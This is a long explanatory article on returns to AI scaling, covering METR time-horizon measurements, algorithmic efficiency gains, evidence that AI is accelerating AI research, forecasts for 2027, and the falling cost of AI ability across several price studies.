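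Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken literally, this means the compute required rises more steeply with intelligence than the power needed to overcome drag rises with an aircraft's speed. Doubling an aircraft's speed at a given height takes eight times the power whatever its starting speed, at least until it nears the speed of sound. But if every ten points on a test took ten times the compute, going from 10 points to 20 would take ten times the compute, going from 20 to 40 would take a hundred times, and going from 40 to 80 would take ten thousand times. Altman was still optimistic because he also claimed that the economic value of intelligence rises even faster than its cost.

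The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that scaling has been a huge success even though the laws that inspired it show extremely poor returns. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that a common kind of chart hides these poor returns. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it plotted test scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the compute. The scores rose in a straight line, which looks like steady progress but means that equal gains required ever larger amounts of compute.

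Simple repetition can produce a similar line. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give it 63%, and 1,000 make success almost certain. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that repeated attempts on several tests produced curves that were nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 did better than brute force but points out that OpenAI's chart could not show this.

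Ord's other example is o3, o1's successor, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. The high-compute version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. Ord (2025) noted that the test's organizers raised their cost estimate for the low-compute version tenfold a few months later, so the high-compute version may really have cost nearer $30,000 per puzzle. Based on past declines, Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, making o3's result affordable in about five years. Ord was right that o3's score did not represent a few months of ordinary progress, but costs fell much faster than forecast. In December 2025 the organizers reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle.

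Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questions how well compute explains ability. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger models are always better, and *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that they are not. The main evidence, as Dubach (2026) describes it in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, is two years of results from a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

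Parameter counts exaggerate this difference, though. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. The DeepMind formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon, so Llama's advantage must come from things the formula leaves out, such as better text and training methods. Hooker's evidence is therefore strong against predicting a model's ability from its size or compute alone, but weaker against scaling itself, because a laboratory with better methods can still improve its models by adding compute.

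### Why small gains in accuracy can matter a lot

Few people use AI to predict the next token of an existing text, so the loss matters mainly as a guide to other abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often conflate. Experiments can test the first claim, that error falls as a power of compute. They consider the second, that new abilities appear as error falls, unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

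The choice of scale also affects whether returns look good or bad. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, a measure that grows exponentially with that score rises as a power of compute. Neither measure is obviously right, so it helps to choose a scale whose units mean something to users.

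The length of task a model can complete is one such scale, and Ord's own work suggests why it can grow quickly. Ord's simple model of AI agents assumes a constant chance of failure during each minute that a person would need for the task. If that chance is 1%, the agent has even odds of completing a 69-minute task. Cutting the chance to 0.5% doubles this length to about 138 minutes, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to about eleven and a half hours. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% would barely raise the score on a test of single steps, but under Ord's assumption it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

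### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this length directly. The method, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), starts with skilled people attempting tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

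P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

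METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast about 24 hours for the end of the year. By March that forecast already seemed much too conservative.

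By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR responded by adding tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended, in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate.

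A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase a year. Frontier training compute grows only about 1.6-fold in 3.6 months, or about 2.3-fold if a threefold yearly gain from better methods is counted as extra compute. Both figures are far below the eightfold increase in power needed to double a vehicle's speed. Comparing the two trends does not isolate the effect of compute, because laboratories also changed how they trained models and let them reason for longer. But it does show that the same decade of progress can look like sharply diminishing returns on one scale and increasing returns on another.

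### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

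A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore relatively easy to achieve, which makes the recent pace more impressive but also makes a straight extrapolation less reliable.

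A larger problem is that METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempt them have no prior knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. Under Ord's constant-failure model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

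*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizon for the best models on September 1 is 26.7 hours. The central estimates from internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the 26.7-hour figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. That figure was converted into METR's units from scores on a broader index of AI ability, rather than measured by METR. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Still, errors in the human times are far too small to explain a hundredfold gap.

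Forecasts depend more on whether the gap is growing than on its size. If real work were always about a hundred times harder for AI than METR's tasks, AI's horizon on that work would be much shorter but would double just as quickly. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if the pattern continues, METR's doubling time will apply only to the kind of task METR tests.

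### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one likely reason that AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable results. A model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's account that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. The method is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

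METR's November update included work of that harder kind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning also yields less information per unit of compute than ordinary training on text. Each token of a text gives the model something to learn from, whereas a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens. Longer tasks make this worse because the model must generate more tokens before each score.

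Laboratories could increase reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it began as a small part of total training compute. If it takes 1% of the total, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it takes half, using ten times as much raises the total 5.5-fold. For this reason *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth was still about tenfold a year in METR's November update. But the arithmetic still holds, and future gains from reinforcement learning will depend more on the growth of total compute.

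### Returns to longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make use of longer reasoning, which takes more compute at inference. Ord (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that was probably its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model's score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced. Ord then split its advantage over the earlier model into the gain at the same answer length and the further gain from longer answers. Longer answers accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on three tests, though the training enabled the model to benefit from longer reasoning. These results come from a single pair of models that are now old.

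If this split is typical of newer models, much of the cost of higher scores recurs with every use. A laboratory trains a model once and can spread the expense over billions of answers, but a user who wants ten times as much reasoning pays for about ten times as many tokens on each question. Ord argues that real progress would mean a steeper line or a higher final score, and that reaching the same scores with a constant factor less compute is a modest achievement. That standard is too strict when costs keep falling, because a fourfold saving every year compounds to about a thousandfold in five years, enough to cut the price of a $3,000 answer to $3.

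The expense also matters less when one answer has lasting value. A team that needs a single proof or a working program pays for the extra reasoning once and can reuse the result indefinitely, while a company that handles millions of routine questions pays for it on each one.

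## Algorithmic progress and the research behind it

Expensive AI answers become cheap within a few years, mostly because of better methods rather than better chips. These savings can continue only as long as laboratories can do the research each new method requires. In semiconductors, the amount of research needed for each improvement kept growing. The same may be true in AI, but AI has begun to do some of the research itself.

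### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of ability and comparing how much training compute an older and a newer method need to reach it. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. A total gain of F over n years averages a factor of F^(1/n) a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures how much ability rises when compute is held fixed.

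In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019, newer methods could match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they predate models that reason at length.

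Later work on the same period has revised the total downward. Whitfill argued in 2025 that newer models also used more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, and that correcting for this may shrink Ho's total about tenfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt the total from individual innovations and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026.

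| Ability held fixed | Period | Compute saving | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Language-model loss, from past models | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200× | 2.0× |
| Language-model loss, from individual innovations | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 700× | 2.5× |

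Ho's own fitted rate was a little higher than the simple average, at 2.83× a year, or a doubling every eight months. Small differences in yearly rates matter because the gap between 2.0× and 2.5× a year compounds to more than tenfold over 11 years. These rates leave out much of what has changed recently. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in basic training compute, although those models also need more compute for every answer.

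### Ability per parameter

Measuring progress by parameters instead of operations gives a much faster rate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion would, its density is 2. Under the proposed law, the density of the best models doubles every few months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests the law, uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, equivalent to growth of about 11× a year.

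Higher density mostly reduces the compute needed to run a model. It does not imply that training takes 11 times less compute every year, because a laboratory can halve a model's parameters, double its training text and, by the 6ND rule, use the same compute as before.

The law also fails for some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured how many facts 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 could recall. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size would have gained about 15 points a year. They gained less than 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. New methods have improved reasoning at a given model size but not factual recall, so small models may catch up with large ones in mathematics and still know fewer facts.

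### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which innovations had saved the most compute. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models since 2017, and undid its improvements one at a time. These covered five parts of the design:

- the activation function, a simple formula applied inside the network
- the way the model keeps track of word order
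- normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range
- the schedule for how large each training adjustment should be
- the optimizer, which works out the adjustments

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and common schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

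The large gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, a standard choice was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a ratio of about 77 at the amounts of compute that laboratories used in 2017.

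At 2023 levels, the switch from LSTMs accounts for a 352-fold saving even if laboratories still followed OpenAI's early rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. DeepMind's correction of that rule adds a factor of 3.7. The correction had little effect at the sizes OpenAI originally tested, so its benefit also grows with scale. Everything else adds a factor of about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes make up 88% of the total.

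Algorithms can appear to improve steadily without new inventions, because some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory trained the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year and invented nothing, its methods would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with a plainer Transformer, they would remain twice as efficient and show no yearly improvement.

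That 63% depends on compute growing about 4.1-fold a year. If laboratories stopped raising their budgets and their compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year, the same relationship would give an improvement of only about 15%. Slower compute growth would also make good methods harder to discover, because a method that works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Forecasts that treat hardware and algorithms as independent sources of progress therefore probably understate how much a compute slowdown would hold it back.

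The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Engineers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers, and equally well-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the measured exponents is off by 25% in either direction. But the analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in training data.

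### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law also looked steadier than the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

For chips, the growth rate is that of Moore's law. The effective number of researchers is the industry's research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it includes equipment as well as people. Keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many of these researchers as in the early 1970s, so the productivity of each must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Each two-year doubling needed about 15% more researchers than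 the one before.

The calculation measures progress in percentages, so going from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A researcher in 2014 therefore counts as less productive than one in 1971, despite helping to add far more transistors. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether an exponential trend can continue. The decline in productivity extends beyond chips. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes rising research effort across varied fields, and the blog Nintil cites a follow-up study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

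The chip industry could pay for 18 times the research because its sales grew faster than its prices fell. Moore's law shows that exponential improvement can continue for decades while ideas get harder to find, if research effort also grows exponentially.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat the calculation for AI. Cunningham and colleagues count two of its main inputs among the biggest unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, and how they divide research spending among people, data and compute. But they cite studies of past progress in software and AI which suggest that, without help from AI, progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

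The yearly averages above also suggest that AI ideas are getting harder to find. The saving has stayed at roughly two to three times a year while laboratories hired many more researchers and gave them much more compute for testing ideas. If ideas had stayed as easy to find, progress should have sped up. The estimates are too rough to show whether ideas are getting harder to find at a faster or slower rate than in semiconductors.

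### AI as a research tool

Engineers have long used software running on existing chips to arrange and check the transistors in better ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have some kind of feedback loop. In semiconductors, the loop helped but wasn't enough to make progress self-sustaining, since research effort rose 18-fold even with the help of better design software.

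AI could form a stronger loop because it can take over more of the research. It already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but more code does not bring a proportional gain in progress. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. In that case, even instant coding could only double their output.

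Measuring the speedup directly has become difficult, partly because the tools have improved. METR had run trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In February, METR (2026) warned that its newer data were unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speedup too small. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4–2× and its speed by 3×. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

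The best evidence comes from one laboratory, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

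Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialized for the tests. The 80% figure is harder to check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused most of it.

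### From faster research to forecasts for 2027

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

Finding better methods takes researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, so a two- to threefold speedup from labor alone requires four to nine times as much of it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models.

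In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's findings to forecast what comes next. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

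All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most optimistic forecaster previously gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

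Several calculations support the new dates. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027. Extending researchers' self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median date is February 2027.

These calculations offer less independent support than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their biggest single source of evidence, and several other inputs are also Anthropic's data or its staff's estimates. If AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR guesses, several of the dates would be later.

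### Experiments still need compute

An AI system can propose a new training method in minutes, but a laboratory still has to train models to find out whether it works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If experimental compute is fixed, doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labor. If the laboratory also doubles its experimental compute, it only has to double its labor, and labor then accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would make AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half once growth in experimental compute is included.

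Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas, which can grow even if the final training runs do not. The argument rests mainly on incentives, since a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to give them more compute. That extra compute also seems at least partly related to AI, because AI made it worth buying. But the company still has to obtain the chips, and it cannot copy them as it can copy an AI researcher.

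Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute:

a + bc > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when existing methods are 1% better. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The AI loop adds bc, where c is the percentage by which 1% better methods raise AI's capabilities and b is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI raises the rate of discovery. If a were 0.6 and c were 0.5, for example, b would have to exceed 0.8 for a + bc to exceed 1. A shortage of compute for experiments lowers b, because extra ideas help less when they can't all be tested.

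In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to make a rough estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reported speedups implied about 9%, although that figure had been rising. METR's later finding does not contradict this, because AI can make research much faster for a year or two even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

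METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is. AI can also ease a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments or writing more efficient code.

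How much this helps depends on how small a useful experiment can be. If AI researchers can find most improvements with small models, a laboratory can run a huge number of tests on the chips it already has. If the important improvements resemble the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, researchers will need large, expensive runs to recognize them, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

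## Falling unit costs

The price of a transistor fell by more than 30% a year for half a century, and anyone could check this by dividing the price of a chip by the number of transistors on it. This measure makes sense because every transistor does the same simple job, and a cheap one does it as well as an expensive one. AI ability does not come in identical units. Estimates of how fast it is getting cheaper range from about 40% a year, which is ordinary for computing, to a factor of 900 a year. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers hold fixed.

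### Why token prices are not enough

Companies sell AI by the token, but tokens from different models are different products. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found prices from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens. Sellers also charge several rates for the same model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that text a model writes costs more per token than text it reads, and text it has already processed and stored (cached) costs much less.

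Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of about nine but the cost fell by a factor of three, which implies that each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much. Token prices alone would therefore give the false impression that AI was getting more expensive.

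### Building a fixed-ability price

To track the price of a fixed level of ability, researchers choose a test and a score, find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fit a trend to the prices. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for six tests. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. That is a low bar, since guessing among four choices would score about 25%.

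| Date | Cheapest model so far to score at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted trend has the form

ln P = a − bt

where P is the price and t is time in years, so the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. Here b is about 3.7, which gives a factor of 40. Using only the first and last prices would give about 27. The fitted line is steeper because most of the fall came in the middle, when the price dropped more than 100-fold in six months. It then hardly moved for seven months.

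Repeating this for other scores and tests gives the range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure appears to describe the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, across a series of four models, and the annual rate is extrapolated from that fall. At the slow end, the price of matching an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test fell 27-fold in 18 months, or about 9-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

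### Counting the whole cost of an answer

Epoch AI's newer estimate uses the cost of answering each question, which reflects both the number of tokens and their price. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes $0.0004 for GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a roughly 725-fold fall.

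The cost in that example fell faster than average partly because the ability was new. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a summary of the Epoch AI report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says that the cost of achieving a score that has just become the best available falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. The decline slows after about two years.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They related the cost of running a test to both the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They estimate that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year on average, but the rate varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their evidence for software engineering is much weaker, since they had only 13 suitable prices and the 90% confidence interval includes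 the possibility that costs did not fall.

In the 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the total fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. The 2025 version describes this as the fall in the price of ability that was state of the art in 2023. If the fall took two and a half to three years, the rate was 10- to 16-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's.

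### Slower declines across the whole market

Economists who build price indexes usually want the price of a typical product rather than the cheapest one that passes a test. A hedonic index does this by estimating how price depends on a product's features, then calculating how the price of a product with fixed features changes. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built such an index from models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Holding ability, speed and several other features constant, they found that prices fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, from February 2024 to October 2026.

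The price of ability fell because new models offered more of it for the money. Hardly any of the drop came from sellers cutting the prices of existing models. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and two heavily used models became more expensive when their promotional launch prices ended.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower decline of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed the same models from month to month fell only 7% a year. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

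Zhu's estimate also depends on the tests used to measure ability. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models may have trained on the questions. Removing those six tests hardly changed the ranking of the models but lowered the estimated decline. Across all the main versions of the estimate, the decline ranged from 29% to 59% a year.

Du's method controls for much less. Du grouped 62 prices into economy, mid-tier and flagship models and fitted a separate trend to each group. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but the trends fit poorly, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation in prices respectively. Du sorted the models largely by price, so a given level of ability moves into a lower tier once it becomes cheap enough. These half-lives therefore describe prices within market segments rather than the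 price of a fixed level of ability.

| Study | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | Price after three years, starting at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Test score, counting tokens used | 13× (92%) | $0.05 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, counting tokens used | 5–10× (80–90%) | $0.10–$0.80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ability and other features, per token | 3.4× (71%) | $2.40 |
| Du, economy models | Market segment, per token | 1.9× (47%) | $15 |
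| Zhu | Ability, per token | 1.7× (40%) | $22 |

Zhu's data suggest that the gap arises only partly because the cheapest model improves faster than the typical one. Among models above a fixed level of ability, the lowest price per token fell 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level, which is still far slower than Epoch AI's 92%.

The choice of test probably matters more. Zhu combines results from 64 tests, whereas a model usually has to do well on only one to count toward a fixed-ability price. A small model can match an older, larger one on science questions but still be worse at other tasks. For example, small models have caught up in reasoning but not in factual recall. Epoch AI's estimate also counts savings from models that need fewer tokens, and it begins in 2023, before some of the largest price falls. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but the usable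 data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so this result does not contradict the 13-fold figure.

The faster rates are the better guide for a company that has one well-defined task, can test cheap models on it and is willing to switch. A company that wants a generally capable assistant should expect a rate closer to the slower ones.

### Prices at the frontier

Flagship prices show no clear trend. Du's fitted curve for them has a half-life of 3.6 years but explains only 3% of the variation. Reasoning models are part of the reason. Du found that they cost 83 times as much per token as other models in the third quarter of 2024, and about half as much in early 2025. The drop came after the Chinese company DeepSeek priced its R1 model at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as evidence that much of the earlier premium was profit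 rather than cost.

The best models also tend to use more tokens, which is one reason the cost of running them rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues report that running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, now costs thousands of dollars for some models. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering, where record scores improved 12–14% faster than cost-adjusted ones.

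Buyers can often avoid most of this expense by choosing a slightly less capable model. The venture investor Tunguz estimates that premium models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest competitive tier for about a fifth more measured intelligence. That difference could matter little for a simple task but determine whether a model can do a difficult one. Frontier models also cost more partly because they do longer tasks. Spending $50 to have a model do a job that would take an engineer a week is more expensive than spending a cent to have one answer a question, but it may be better value.

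### Falling prices and falling costs

A price can fall because the product costs less to supply or because the seller accepts a smaller margin. Suppose a company charges $100 for tokens that cost it $20 to produce. If competition brings the price down to $25, buyers pay a quarter as much even though the production cost has not changed. The company cannot cut its price by the same factor again without finding cheaper ways to produce tokens.

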